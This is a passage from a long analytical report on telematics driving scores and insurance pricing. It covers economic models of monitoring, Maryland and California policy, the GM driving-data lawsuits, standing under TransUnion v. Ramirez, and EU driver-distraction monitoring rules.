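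They then repeated the calculation assuming that monitoring did not make anyone drive more safely. The total gain fell to $4.8, so safer driving accounts for 64 per cent of the original gain. (The incentive effect also explains 64 per cent of the gap in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers, but this is a coincidence.) Better-informed pricing added little because liability insurance is compulsory, so cheaper cover cannot bring in many new buyers. Safer drivers bought slightly more cover, but average cover rose by only 0.28 per cent.

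The $11.6 gain to drivers assumes that the insurer keeps its prices for unmonitored drivers constant, as it did in reality, and that competitors' prices also stay constant. In the model, competitors therefore earn less profit when they lose their safest customers. If they instead raised prices as insurer A did, drivers who refused monitoring would bear part of that loss.

### What would remain if drivers did not know

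Hidden monitoring gives drivers no incentive to drive more safely, so the part of the gain that comes from safer driving, about $8.5 of the $13.3, would disappear, leaving about $4.8, or roughly a third. This is an inference from Jin and Vasserman's results, because they did not model hidden monitoring.

The true remainder could be larger or smaller. A hidden scheme could score every driver instead of a few volunteers, which would allow more accurate pricing. If the car already had the equipment, the insurer would also save the $35 per monitored driver that the model includes for running the programme. But the $4.8 comes from a programme that customers chose to join, and many who expected a bad score stayed out. Unaware drivers would not feel the $93 cost of monitoring, but they would still lose privacy, and people disagree about whether to count a loss that nobody notices.

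Hidden scoring would probably also leave drivers with a smaller share of any remaining gain. An insurer that needs drivers' permission has to offer them something for it. If insurer B already held Ana's data, it could offer her $590 instead of $500, and she would not know her record was worth more. Carla could no longer protect herself by refusing to take part, and any insurer that saw her score could turn her away.

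### How the insurer recovers its money

An insurer that pays people to accept monitoring has to earn the money back. Jin and Vasserman call this "invest-and-harvest". The insurer invests by offering a discount at sign-up. At renewal it knows which drivers are safe and its competitors do not, so it can keep part of the savings from insuring them. If a driver turns out to be 30 per cent safer than expected, the insurer might offer a discount much smaller than 30 per cent and still be confident that no competitor will offer more. Customers who received discounts were less likely than unmonitored customers to leave over price.

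In Jin and Vasserman's model, the insurer profits most by offering a much larger discount at sign-up and less generous pricing at renewal. They compared this strategy with the insurer's actual prices and with a rule that forces the insurer to share its monitoring data with competitors. Money figures are in dollars per driver per year, and "consumer welfare" values drivers' gains after allowing for price, risk and dislike of monitoring.

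| | Actual prices | Most profitable prices | Forced data sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of market monitored | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Sign-up discount | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Monitoring insurer's profit | $46.5 | $61.2 | $49.3 |
| Competitors' profit | $149.2 | $138.2 | $147.1 |
| Consumer welfare, compared with actual prices | – | +$4.7 | +$2.2 |

If insurers had to share their monitoring data, competitors could win over safe drivers without having paid to find them. They would offer monitored customers better terms, but the original insurer would then have less reason to pay people to join. It would cut its sign-up discount from 22.1 to 8.3 per cent, and fewer people would accept monitoring. The paper therefore concludes that forced sharing would reduce both monitoring and consumer welfare.

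That conclusion comes from comparing forced sharing with the most profitable prices, which the insurer was not charging. Drivers are $2.2 better off under forced sharing than under the insurer's actual prices, and slightly more of them accept monitoring. Part of that improvement comes from the insurer setting new prices in the simulation, so sharing doesn't account for all of it. The paper therefore gives good reason to expect sharing to weaken an insurer's incentive to collect data, but weaker reason to think it would leave drivers worse off than they were.

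The simulation also assumes that competitors can read and trust the shared data, that they all respond in the same way and that none of them runs its own programme. The last assumption was true in the three states until the second half of 2016 but is now out of date. Jin and Vasserman expect their overall result to hold anyway. They suggest a rule like a patent, which would give an insurer sole use of the data for a short time and then require it to share the data.

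Their argument does not apply well to data that carmakers collect without drivers' knowledge. GM sold its records to companies that could supply many insurers. It had not paid drivers to produce those records, so there was no sign-up discount for a sharing rule to reduce.

### What happened to actual premiums

The most detailed official figures come from the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Telematics Survey Report* (2025). The state regulator surveyed 18 insurers with 81 per cent of the market, 16 of which had telematics programmes. About 13 per cent of their policies were enrolled in 2023, up from 9.5 per cent in 2021. Among the 263,703 enrolled policies whose price could change at renewal:

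- the driving score lowered the premium for 82,170 policies, or 31.2 per cent
- it raised the premium for 62,233, or 23.6 per cent
- it made no difference for the other 119,300, or 45.2 per cent.

The figures don't quite support the regulator's conclusion that enrolling had "only a 31.16% chance" of lowering a policyholder's premium. Many of the insurers set a score once and keep it until the customer asks for a new one. A driver who earned a discount in 2021 and still had it in 2023 would probably count as "no change" while saving money every month. Some people who joined in 2023 did not reach a renewal until 2024, which also inflates the "no change" group. Some of the increases may have come from losing a sign-up discount, which could leave the driver paying no more than before joining.

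Other gaps in the data could make the programmes look better than they are. The survey left out people who cancelled their policy or quit the programme during the year, and drivers with bad scores had the most reason to do so. It also did not record how large the increases and decreases were, so the average driver could have gained or lost.

In 2026, California's insurance department cited Maryland's 2023 figures in a letter saying that savings "remain generally unproven and varied", according to CalMatters' *Proposal would allow drivers to trade personal data for potentially lower insurance*.

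Drivers' own reports are more favourable. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, surveyed 40,566 policyholders in 2024, and those who used telematics reported a median saving of $120 a year. Consumer Reports' *Usage-Based Car Insurance Can Save You Money* gives a median of $245 for policies that included younger drivers and $93 for people aged 70 or over. The median was $186 for Black, $174 for Latino, $109 for Asian and $98 for white policyholders.

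These are the savings customers think they got, and like Ben, they may be comparing their price with one that had already risen. The larger savings for Black and Latino drivers may also partly reflect higher starting prices. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Auto Insurance Rating Factors By Demographics* (2025), insurers often charge more to renters, manual workers and people with poor credit, and Black and Latino drivers are overrepresented in the groups that pay more. A 10 per cent discount is worth $186 on a premium of $1,860 but $98 on one of $980. Scoring could therefore save these drivers a meaningful amount and still leave them with higher bills than white drivers.

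Typical discounts can be much smaller than the advertised maximum. Geico advertises up to 25 per cent for its phone-based programme, but the Consumer Federation told Consumer Reports that about 10 per cent is more usual.

### Drivers who cannot change their score

Some parts of a driving score, such as the contextual score in the app that Cevolini and colleagues studied, depend more on a person's circumstances than on how they drive. Scott Holeman of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, told Consumer Reports that the biggest discounts go to people who drive little and avoid driving at rush hour or at night. Retired people can usually do that, but a hospital cleaner whose shift ends at 2 a.m. cannot. Someone who lives in a congested district may also have to brake hard more often.

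Consumer Reports and the Consumer Federation warned ten large insurers in a letter that driving scores may hurt late-shift workers, many of whom are poor or from racial minorities. AB 311's opponents gave much the same warning. The letter does not estimate how much more these drivers pay, and Maryland did not ask insurers about it. The claim fits the published scoring rules, but nobody has yet measured the effect on premiums across a whole market.

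Drivers from neighbourhoods with more non-white residents, however, might do better with a driving score than with a record of traffic tickets. William Cai, Sharad Goel and colleagues (2022) compared telematics records of speeding with police stops in several American cities. Speeding was unrelated to a neighbourhood's racial make-up, but police made more speeding stops in those neighbourhoods, even after the researchers allowed for differences in speeding. The study covers only speeding, so it does not address the late-shift objection, which is about time of day.

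Insurers reply that these factors predict claims. *Data Mining of Telematics Data* (2023), an analysis of records from a large European insurer, found that higher top speeds, more night driving and more harsh braking all went with more claims. But the link between night driving and claims can arise in two ways, with different consequences for the cleaner.

If night drivers make more claims mainly because some of them are drunk or exhausted, a woman whose job requires her to drive at night pays for other people's behaviour. The score has then put her in a new pool, based on hours instead of age. Better data, such as her own braking and speed at night, could separate her from the others. If darkness itself makes driving more dangerous, she does cost more to insure, and the score is accurate for her. Whether she should pay for a risk that comes with her job is then a question of fairness, which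 claims data can't be used to settle.

Either way, penalising night driving gives her no useful incentive, since she can't choose her shift. Casey Kempton of the insurer Nationwide describes telematics as a way to assess actual driving behaviour instead of proxies, according to Insurance Business' *Telematics policy draft faces pushback*. That description fits braking and phone use better than time of day. But vehicle testers at Consumer Reports warn that drivers may roll through stop signs to avoid a hard-braking penalty, which would endanger pedestrians and other drivers.

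### California's AB 311

California considered a way to allow driving scores without penalising night workers. Assemblymember Tina McKinnor's bill, AB 311, would have let drivers choose telematics in place of their official driving record, which lists traffic violations and at-fault crashes. The July 2026 text of the California Legislature's *Consumer Driving Data Protection Act of 2026* (2026) limited insurers to data on speed, dangerous braking, stopping at signs and red lights, and frequent lane changes. It banned them from collecting data on when or where people drove, and from surcharging anyone who declined telematics.

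The limits were hard to reconcile. An insurer could hardly tell whether a driver had kept to the speed limit or stopped at a stop sign without knowing where the car was. Obeying the location ban strictly might have left insurers with little more than data on braking and lane changes, but if regulators had relaxed it, insurers would have held the location data that privacy groups feared.

The bill's sponsor, Streets Are For Everyone, argued for it on road-safety grounds. Drawing on the study by Cai and colleagues, the bill's findings added a fairness argument that an official record shows only the offences police catch, so it partly reflects where they patrol. Darmiento (2026) reported in *Bill that would have allowed insurers to track driving habits dies* that telematics could also offer the lowest premiums to drivers with poor records who improved.

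The insurance department said the bill would weaken the protections of Proposition 103. It also worried that insurers could shift responsibility to vendors. That worry had some basis, because the July text made an insurer liable for a vendor's violations only if it "knew, or reasonably should have known" of them and did nothing. This limit would have mattered in practice, since 11 of the 16 insurers with programmes in Maryland used an outside company to collect the data.

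The Consumer Federation of America's most concrete objection concerned the Good Driver Discount, which gives Californians with clean records at least 20 per cent off. The bill guaranteed the discount for the first policy term with telematics, but after that the insurer could use the driving score to decide whether a driver kept it. A driver who had never had a crash or a ticket could then lose the discount. Losing a 20 per cent discount would raise an $800 premium to $1,000, an increase of 25 per cent.

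The bill gave her some protection by requiring the insurer to let her see her data before using it. She could then accept the rating, delete the data and try again for at least 30 days, or leave the programme. At that stage the insurer also had to show her where she could improve, but it did not have to tell her the resulting price, so she might not know that she needed to leave until she was charged the higher premium.

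The ban on surcharges might not have protected drivers who stayed out, either. If enough safe drivers left traditional rating, an insurer could obey the ban and still ask the state to approve a higher base price for everyone who remained. In the example, Carla's price rises even though no one surcharges her for refusing. California's insurance commissioner must approve rates in advance, which might have limited such increases.

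The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, ending its chances for the year, according to CalMatters' *AB 311* (2026). Allison Adey, who represents insurers at the Personal Insurance Federation of California, told Capitol Weekly that they had been "very, very close" to settling the department's concerns. Carmen Balber of Consumer Watchdog argued that lawmakers who want to end the public's right to see what goes into a premium should ask the voters. Jane Kim, a 2026 candidate for insurance commissioner, said she was sceptical of telematics, mainly because of data collection.

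### Data that would show who gains

A few extra questions could make Maryland's survey much more informative. In its letter to the regulator, *Clarification of Requirements for Insurers' Use of Telematics Programs* (2025), the Consumer Federation of America asked for the average size of price increases and decreases, the incomes of people who take part, and average price changes by postcode or census tract. It also asked how many people insurers had refused or dropped because of driving data. Results by income and neighbourhood would begin to test the late-shift objection, though a direct test would need data on what time of day people drive.

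Regulators would also need to know what each driver would have paid without a score. Insurers can calculate this easily by leaving out the adjustment for the score. AB 311 would have required them to quote a comparable traditional price next to any telematics price. Comparing the two would show which scored drivers pay less, but not how prices change for people like Carla, who never joined. To see that, regulators would have to track the base price for unscored customers as telematics spreads, and allow for changes in repair costs and crash rates.

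The total gain depends on claims as well as prices. If claims fall by $50 per driver and premiums by $20, insurers or their vendors are keeping most of the benefit of safer driving. If premiums fall for some drivers and rise by the same amount for others while claims stay the same, scoring has only moved money from one group to the other. When drivers are scored without their knowledge, regulators would also need a list of the people whose reports insurers bought, because those people cannot report a gain or loss they don't know about.

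## Why those harmed cannot see the harm or find who is responsible

In December 2023, the insurer USAA told Chad Weaver, who had a 2023 Chevrolet Corvette, that his premium would rise by about $50 a month, but did not say why. Weaver says he had no claims, accidents or speeding tickets, but that USAA had looked at his LexisNexis driving report that same month. His account comes from a lawsuit, and no court has tested it. The increase was large enough to notice, but a driver who pays a few dollars more a month because of a hidden score is much less likely to look for a cause.

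### Why the loss goes unnoticed

The price on an insurance renewal notice reflects repair costs, the driver's age and address, past claims and much else. To isolate the effect of a score, a driver would need to know what the same insurer would have charged without it. People can occasionally make such a comparison. In 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled with iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software rejected older job applicants. One rejected applicant had applied again with a later birth date and got an interview. A driver can't run the same test, because they can't submit a second driving record.

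Even a driver who suspected an overcharge might have no reason to pursue it. Suppose a faulty scoring rule adds $12 a year to each of a million drivers' premiums. Together they lose $12 million a year, but the loss is less than 1 per cent for a driver paying $1,264 a year, the average in Jin and Vasserman's study. An hour with a lawyer at $300 would cost as much as 25 years of the overcharge.

The same error is easy to find by comparing many drivers' premiums. Suppose that ordinary changes at renewal vary between drivers with a standard deviation of $120, ten times the $12 overcharge. By a common rule of thumb, a test needs about 16 × (120 ÷ 12)², or 1,600, drivers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. An analyst who compared the premiums of 1,600 drivers scored by the faulty rule with those of 1,600 similar drivers scored without it would therefore probably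 find the error, which none of the million drivers could see individually.

Evidence of this kind seems to matter a great deal in disputes. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, including the iTutorGroup case. Among those that had ended, people won 101 of the 109 in which they had some evidence of how the system behaved, and 1 of the 11 in which they had none. Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which disputes get as far as a formal challenge. The coding may also widen the gap, because Stewart counted people as having partial evidence if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and such people probably had stronger cases to begin with.

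American law usually handles small, widespread losses through class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected. Companies can often block these suits through their terms of service. According to CarPro's *Clicking I Accept on Your Car's Screen Is Not Wise*, a driver named Siefke sued Toyota, Progressive and the data company Connected Analytic Services over the sharing of his driving data, but the judge sent the case to private arbitration because Siefke had accepted Toyota's terms for connected services. Differences between the people affected can also prevent a class action. According to the law firm Duane Morris, a federal court in California refused to let a group of internet users sue together over online tracking, partly because each person's consent raised separate questions.

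### Errors that the driver cannot correct

Weaver is one of 47 drivers named as plaintiffs in a consolidated lawsuit against General Motors (GM), its subsidiary OnStar, LexisNexis and Verisk. Many of them say they requested their reports and found mistakes. Judge Thomas Thrash of the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia summarised their claims in *In re: Consumer Vehicle Driving Data Tracking Collection* (April 2026). At that stage of the case, he had to assume that the claims were true.

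The commonest specific mistake, which 28 of the 47 allege, is that a report recorded someone else's driving as theirs. Others describe errors that are harder to explain:

- Jennifer Melberg's report listed many trips of about a mile or less, lasting under five minutes, with several instances of hard braking and acceleration.
- Michael Montgomery's report contained a name he had never used and another person's social security number.
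- Grace Gilmore's report listed addresses where she had never lived.
- Some LexisNexis data showed a negative number of driving events, which is impossible.

LexisNexis and Verisk replied that insurers assess the risk of the vehicle, so it does not matter who was driving. Thrash was not persuaded, because the reports named individuals and would stay attached to them when their circumstances changed. A mother whose teenage son drives her car may reasonably pay more while he lives with her. If he moves out and buys his own car, the report under her name still includes his braking.

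All the plaintiffs also object that the reports leave out the context of an event, such as a hard brake that avoided a crash. A driver has little chance of correcting this, because the measurement is accurate and the driver's only evidence of the reason for braking is a months-old memory. Systems that look for drowsy or drunk drivers can raise false alarms that are just as hard to disprove. LexisNexis and Verisk argued that the law does not require them to supply context, and cited a case about late debt payments. Thrash thought the comparison was poor because a debt is either overdue or not, while companies define bad driving differently, and a driver could be marked down for high speed while obeying the limit. He did not require the companies to ask drivers for explanations, but held that they must make sure insurers understand what the entries mean.

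The evidence that phone apps record passengers as drivers is weaker, because it rests on the general allegations against Allstate and Arity, whereas many of the GM drivers have read their own reports. If the allegations are right, this error would be even harder to correct, since a bus passenger has no reason to suspect that a driving record exists.

### Many hands

A driver who finds an error or an unexplained increase then has to work out who caused it, and each company in the chain can blame another.

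| Party | What it did | What it can say in its defence |
|---|---|---|
| Carmaker | Collected driving data and sold them | Dealers signed customers up, and customers accepted the terms |
| App maker | Put another company's tracking code in its app | Users allowed access to their location, and the privacy notice mentioned sharing |
| Data broker | Compiled reports on named drivers | It passed on what the carmaker recorded |
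| Score designer | Turned recorded events into a rating | The score only predicts risk, and the insurer sets the price |
| Insurer | Set the premium | The report was one factor among many |

GM blamed independent dealers in the Georgia case, and LexisNexis and Verisk argued that many factors affect premiums, which is also the insurers' best defence. The other defences are hypothetical, but companies in those positions could plausibly make them. One company can also hold several roles. LexisNexis and Verisk each compiled the reports and calculated the scores, and the drivers allege that GM's own insurance business, relaunched in November 2020, used OnStar data to set quotes.

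When many people contribute to a harm, the person whose action directly caused it may not be the one who made the important decisions. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the *problem of many hands*, a phrase that the political theorist Dennis Thompson had used about government officials. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The causes included faulty software, the removal of mechanical safety devices, poor testing and error messages so frequent that operators had learned to ignore them. Nissenbaum worried that people would stop looking for those who were to blame. Among other remedies, she proposed making software producers pay for the harm their software causes, even if they were not careless.

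Nissenbaum's account fits the errors in driving reports. A car's sensors measure a sudden drop in speed, GM labels it "hard braking", a broker files it under the owner's name, and an insurer treats it as a sign of risk. Nobody in the chain knows why the driver braked, and the owner can pay more even if no one intended harm.

It fits the sale of the data less well, because GM and the brokers knew what the others were doing. The drivers allege that Verisk shared revenue with OnStar, and that LexisNexis guaranteed GM a minimum annual payment if it supplied data from enough of the cars it sold. They also say that GM penalised dealers who failed to activate OnStar and rewarded those who did, which would weaken GM's argument that the dealers were responsible. Contracts and payments like these make it fairly easy to tell who did what, but drivers could not do so because they had never seen them.

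The law can divide responsibility in ways that help defendants. The drivers accused GM of breaking a federal computer-fraud law, which requires a loss of at least $5,000. Thrash dismissed the claim because higher premiums resulted from later use of the data, not from GM's access to the car's computers. He also removed the two brokers from 14 claims under state consumer-protection laws. The brokers had argued that they had no direct dealings with drivers. For 12 of the claims, the drivers' lawyers cited no cases in response. For the other two, in Illinois and Pennsylvania, Thrash accepted the argument on its merits because the brokers sold their reports to insurers and drivers had bought nothing from them. The lack of direct dealings that kept drivers from knowing about the brokers therefore also protected the brokers from some of the drivers' claims.

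### TransUnion v. Ramirez

To sue in an American federal court, a person must have *standing*, which includes having suffered a real injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court made this requirement harder to meet for people with errors in files they have never seen.

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer ran a credit check through TransUnion, a consumer reporting agency, which warned that his name matched one on a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The dealer refused to sell him the car, and Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files carried such alerts. A jury awarded them more than $60 million.

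TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 members of the class to businesses during a period of about seven months. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that these people had suffered a concrete harm, similar to defamation, and could sue for damages over the inaccuracies, but that the other 6,332 could not. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared the position of the larger group to that of someone whose enemy writes a defamatory letter and leaves it in a desk drawer. He added that because they had not shown that they even knew about the alerts, they could not claim that the alerts had distressed them.

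Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, argued that Congress had given each person a right to accurate files and that violating it was enough to let that person sue. He also thought the risk of harm was far from speculative, since TransUnion had sent more than a fifth of the misleading reports in seven months.

The ruling matters for hidden driving scores because GM sold data on nearly 10.3 million drivers, and insurers probably requested reports on only some of them. Drivers whose reports reached an insurer resemble the 1,853. Drivers whose files stayed with LexisNexis or Verisk, such as the Californians on whom insurers ordered no reports, look more like the 6,332. But they have a better argument than the 6,332 did, because GM had already passed their data to an outside company, and the Supreme Court listed the disclosure of private information among the harms courts have traditionally recognised.

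Lower courts differ on which harms are concrete enough to sue over. On 23 April 2026, the day after Thrash's ruling, the same Georgia court dismissed a suit over a data breach that affected about 26,000 customers of a cryptocurrency ATM operator, according to Orrick's *Court rules ‘speculative’ identity theft risk insufficient for standing in data breach* (2026). The operator had allegedly waited more than a year to begin telling them. Duane Morris also reports that a federal court in New York dismissed a case against the marketing company Zeta Global because the plaintiffs' general claims about the disclosure of personal information did not show a concrete injury.

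### The Georgia lawsuit

The Georgia case combines about 30 class actions, according to the Miami Herald's *General Motors Forced to Fight Driver Data Claims After Court Ruling*. The plaintiffs want to represent up to 16 million drivers, according to Law360's case-tracking page, *IN RE*. GM argued that they lacked standing, but most of their claims survived. Bloomberg Law's *GM, Analytics Firms Fail to Shake Lawsuit Over Drivers’ Data* (2026) lists federal wiretapping and stored-communications claims against GM and OnStar, and claims against LexisNexis and Verisk under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs consumer reporting agencies. In March, an Illinois judge had also allowed wiretapping and credit-reporting claims against Allstate and Arity to proceed, according to the National Law Review's *MASSIVE WIN FOR PLAINTIFFS* (2026).

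The wiretapping claim could cover drivers who cannot show that their premiums rose. GM argued that driving a car is not a communication. Thrash accepted the drivers' argument that they were sending information to their own cars' computers to get feedback on their driving, and that GM had allegedly intercepted it. He excluded location data, which the wiretap law treats differently, and left open whether GM was a party to the communication.

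Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, drivers must show that an inaccurate report harmed them. Thrash required them only to make it plausible that the report was a "substantial factor" in a higher premium, not to rule out every other cause, and Weaver's account met that standard. But Thrash dismissed the credit-reporting claims of nine plaintiffs who had not alleged a higher premium or any other adverse decision.

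Thrash also limited what some of the others could win by holding that leaving out context could not be a wilful breach of the Act, because no court or regulator had clearly required context for driving data. A person harmed by a wilful breach can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving how much they lost, while a careless breach entitles them only to their actual loss. In the example of the million drivers, a wilful breach would raise each claim from $12 to at least $100 and the total from $12 million to at least $100 million, which might make the case worth bringing. Drivers whose reports contain someone else's trips can still try to prove a wilful breach, but a driver whose only complaint is that a hard brake avoided a crash has to prove the loss, and a hidden score makes that the hardest thing to prove.

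The April ruling decided only which claims could continue. It left for later whether the drivers may sue as a class, whether they agreed to the collection and whether the reports raised their premiums.

### People who never dealt with the company

GM's customers had a contract with GM, but cameras on other people's vehicles can record motorists who have no connection with the company that supplies the cameras. On 24 July 2026, two truck drivers sued Motive, an American company that sells cameras and tracking software to businesses with fleets of vehicles. They allege that Motive secretly used its AI software to run a licence-plate surveillance network "on a massive scale", recording plates with the time and place, according to Law360's *Tech Co.'s 'Mass Surveillance' Tracks U.S. Drivers, Suit Says*. No court has ruled on the allegation.

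According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1617* (2026), the plaintiffs, Adam Dean and Christian Erickson, drove vehicles fitted with Motive's equipment, and they also say that Motive collected their biometric data without proper consent. But a motorist whose plate a passing truck recorded would have had no account, notice or bill that might prompt a question.

Motive describes a much narrower practice in its *License Plate Data Services Addendum*, which took effect on 3 August 2026, ten days after the suit. It says its system tries to read plates only after a collision or near collision, to help the customer investigate, and that it does not sell the data. The addendum does not show what the cameras did before that date. It also makes each fleet customer responsible for obeying plate-reader laws, publishing its own policy where the law requires one, and checking the plate against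 the video. If a customer breaks these terms and someone sues, the customer must cover Motive's costs. A motorist with a complaint might therefore have to find out whose truck had passed. Nissenbaum's problem of many hands usually arises from how complicated work is organised, but here Motive has divided responsibility by contract.

Guillermo Mata sued Digital Recognition Network in 2021 over a database of license plate scans that it allegedly sold to marketers, repossession agents and insurers (TechSpot, 2024). But a plaintiff in such a case may struggle to show harm, even in a state court. Law360's *Data Capture Alone Doesn't Violate Calif. License Plate Law* describes a California appeals court's refusal to revive a proposed class action against a vehicle-location company. The court found that the plaintiff's "subjective belief" that the company had invaded his privacy was not enough.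 Motive faces claims under the same California license plate law.

### How long exposure took

Defenders of the present system can argue that it worked, because drivers complained, a newspaper investigated, and GM stopped selling driving data to the two brokers within days and later agreed to large settlements. Private lawsuits may reveal more, because the companies have to hand over documents in discovery. Judge Thrash left several questions for discovery, including how much data the cars sent to GM automatically.

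But the article did not appear until March 2024, about seven years after GM agreed to supply Verisk and four and a half years after it agreed to supply LexisNexis. More than two years later, the Georgia court had decided only which claims could continue. By then, drivers who overpaid in 2020 had probably renewed their policies several times, and some would have changed insurers or sold the car.

The exposure also depended on federal credit-reporting law, under which drivers received a notice and could request their file. An insurer that scores people using data it collected itself generally has no consumer report, so that law does not require it to send such a notice. The increases that prompted questions were also large, such as Weaver's $50 a month or the 21 per cent rise for Kenn Dahl, the Chevrolet Bolt driver in the newspaper article. The known cases are therefore likely to be the easiest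 to find, and they are weak evidence of how many smaller overcharges remain hidden.

### Records that would show the harm

Measuring the harm would mostly require companies to keep and link records that they already create or could easily create:

- for each report, the person it describes, the insurer that requested it, the date and the contents
- for each premium, the price with and without the score, and the version of the scoring rule
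- for each trip, whatever evidence there is of who was driving, or a note that nobody knows
- for each transfer of data, the source and the wording to which the person agreed.

The report records would separate drivers whose data reached an insurer from those whose data did not, the distinction that was decisive in *TransUnion*. Linked to the premium records, they would also show how much each driver whose data reached an insurer gained or lost. Motive says it logs each licence plate search with the date, plate number, user and purpose. If those logs are complete, a court or regulator could use them to check part of Motive's account.

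Stewart proposes a right for individuals to test a decision by changing the inputs and seeing whether the result changes, without seeing the model. A mother could ask her insurer to recalculate her premium without her son's trips, which would give her the comparison she lacks. But she would first have to know that the score existed, and her result would not reveal a fault that affected a million other people.

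Privacy rules can make past harm harder to prove. The FTC, for example, ordered GM to delete most of its old driving data. Deletion stops further misuse, but it can also destroy the evidence a driver needs to prove an old insurance overcharge. A regulator could avoid much of this conflict by requiring a company to match driving reports to premiums and calculate each driver's loss before it deletes the trip data.

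## Can monitoring required by law be kept from becoming surveillance?

General Motors chose to record its customers' driving. Lawmakers are now requiring carmakers to monitor drivers for safety, and buyers cannot decline the equipment at the dealership. Drivers usually know the equipment is there because it beeps or flashes, but they cannot see whether the car records these alerts or sends the records to anyone.

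The EU requires cars to give a modest warning and restricts what may be done with the data. In the United States, Congress passed a law requiring cars to detect drunk drivers and stop them, but five years later the regulator has not proposed a rule to carry it out.

### What the EU requires

The EU rule covers cars, vans, buses and lorries. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023* (2023), new models have needed a distraction-warning system since 7 July 2024, and every new vehicle since 7 July 2026. The Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/* (2023) set the technical requirements and define distraction by where the driver's eyes point and for how long.

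The system has to warn only when the driver's gaze stays more than 30 degrees below eye level, an area that usually includes the lap, footwell and centre console. The area excludes the windscreen and windows, a 10-degree margin around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to either side. A driver who stares at a phone held up in front of the windscreen may therefore get no warning, unless the carmaker has gone beyond the legal minimum.

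The time allowed depends on speed. The distances below follow from the speeds and times in the rule.

| Speed | Longest gaze before a warning | Distance travelled in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6 seconds | 33 metres |
| 49 km/h | 6 seconds | 82 metres |
| 50 km/h | 3.5 seconds | 49 metres |
| 130 km/h | 3.5 seconds | 126 metres |

The system may take 1.5 seconds longer when conditions that the manufacturer has reported to the authorities make the driver harder to monitor. The warning must combine a visual signal with a sound or a vibration, and it may grow stronger until the driver looks up.

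The law requires carmakers to install the system, which starts monitoring automatically above 20 km/h, after up to a minute of driving for calibration. Drivers can turn off either the warnings or the whole system, depending on which the manufacturer allows, but whatever they turn off comes back on the next time someone starts the vehicle.

### What the system may do with the data

The annexes allow the system to use a camera but forbid it to identify the person in the seat. The system must operate in a closed loop and may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to work. Article 6 of the parent law, Regulation 2019/2144, also bars third parties from ever having access to the data and requires the system to delete them immediately after processing.

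These limits are stricter than anything in the American settlements with GM. The Federal Trade Commission's order lets GM share driving data again after five years if drivers agree. The EU's ban on third-party access puts the limits view into law for one kind of data and has no exception for consent, so a European carmaker could not sell its customers' distraction warnings to an insurer even if they all agreed.

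But the limits apply only to the distraction-warning system, not to the camera itself. If a carmaker used the same camera for a separate feature, such as recognising the driver's face to restore their seat position, the annexes would not apply. General data protection law would, and it often allows such uses if the driver consents. The annexes also don't cover data from the rest of the car, such as the records of braking, acceleration and speed that GM sold.

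This leaves a way around the closed loop. An insurer that wanted to know how often a customer looks at their lap could ask a carmaker to offer an optional "attention score" that uses the same camera with separate software. The driver would then see a screen to accept or decline, as GM's customers did.

### How a vehicle passes the test

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the EU, an authority must grant it *type approval*, a certificate that the model meets the rules. A testing laboratory, known in the rules as a technical service, spot-checks the distraction warning.

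A test driver looks in turn at up to 14 places, including each knee, the gear shifter, the glove box and the infotainment screen. The driver does this once at 20 to 35 km/h and once at 50 to 65 km/h, and keeps looking at each place until the warning comes or is at least three seconds late. The laboratory allows half a second for measurement error, so a warning after four seconds at the higher speed still counts as on time.

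The spot check requires only one test driver. Unless the manufacturer chooses otherwise, that person wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows. A system that struggles with thick glasses, a full beard or a headscarf could therefore pass. The manufacturer must also submit evidence from repeated tests that the system works for a representative part of the EU's drivers, but the spot check does not independently test that evidence.

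The rules are lenient about misses. If the system misses a gaze, the laboratory may test that place twice more, and the system fails only if it misses both times. A system that missed one long gaze in ten, at random, would miss three in a row only once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so it would pass a full round of 28 measurements about 97 per cent of the time. The European Commission says it allows retests because any reading of human behaviour is uncertain, and that it set the requirements at a level the industry could reach while the technology was immature.

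The spot check also counts only missing warnings, not warnings given to attentive drivers. The annexes require manufacturers to minimise false positives but set no limit. A system that gave needless warnings could therefore pass if it stayed quiet for the 15 seconds before each measurement. A false warning does little more than annoy the driver, but a driver whose eyes the camera reads badly may get into the habit of switching the system off at every start. The people for whom it works worst would then lose the protection the law was meant to give them.

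### Drivers who learn the threshold

Drivers can learn a fixed alert threshold. In *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (December 2024), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, raised the concern that alerts might teach drivers that looking away is fine as long as they look back just before the alert.

The EU rule can miss a driver who repeatedly looks away from the road. Its timer keeps running through brief eye movements, within a tolerance the manufacturer sets, but a proper look at the road resets it. A driver at 60 km/h could alternate between looking down for three seconds and up for one, and so have their eyes off the road for 45 seconds of every minute without hearing a warning. The Commission plans to address intermittent distraction in requirements due by July 2027.

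There is some evidence that drivers adapt in this way. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published a study of 14 people who each drove a Tesla Model 3 for about a month. Tesla's driver-assistance software reminded them to pay attention when it sensed too little movement on the steering wheel. The drivers soon learned to respond to the first reminder, so fewer reminders escalated. They also learned the timing and did other things between reminders. In a companion study of Volvo drivers, IIHS found that people were more likely to do other things when the driver-assistance software was on.

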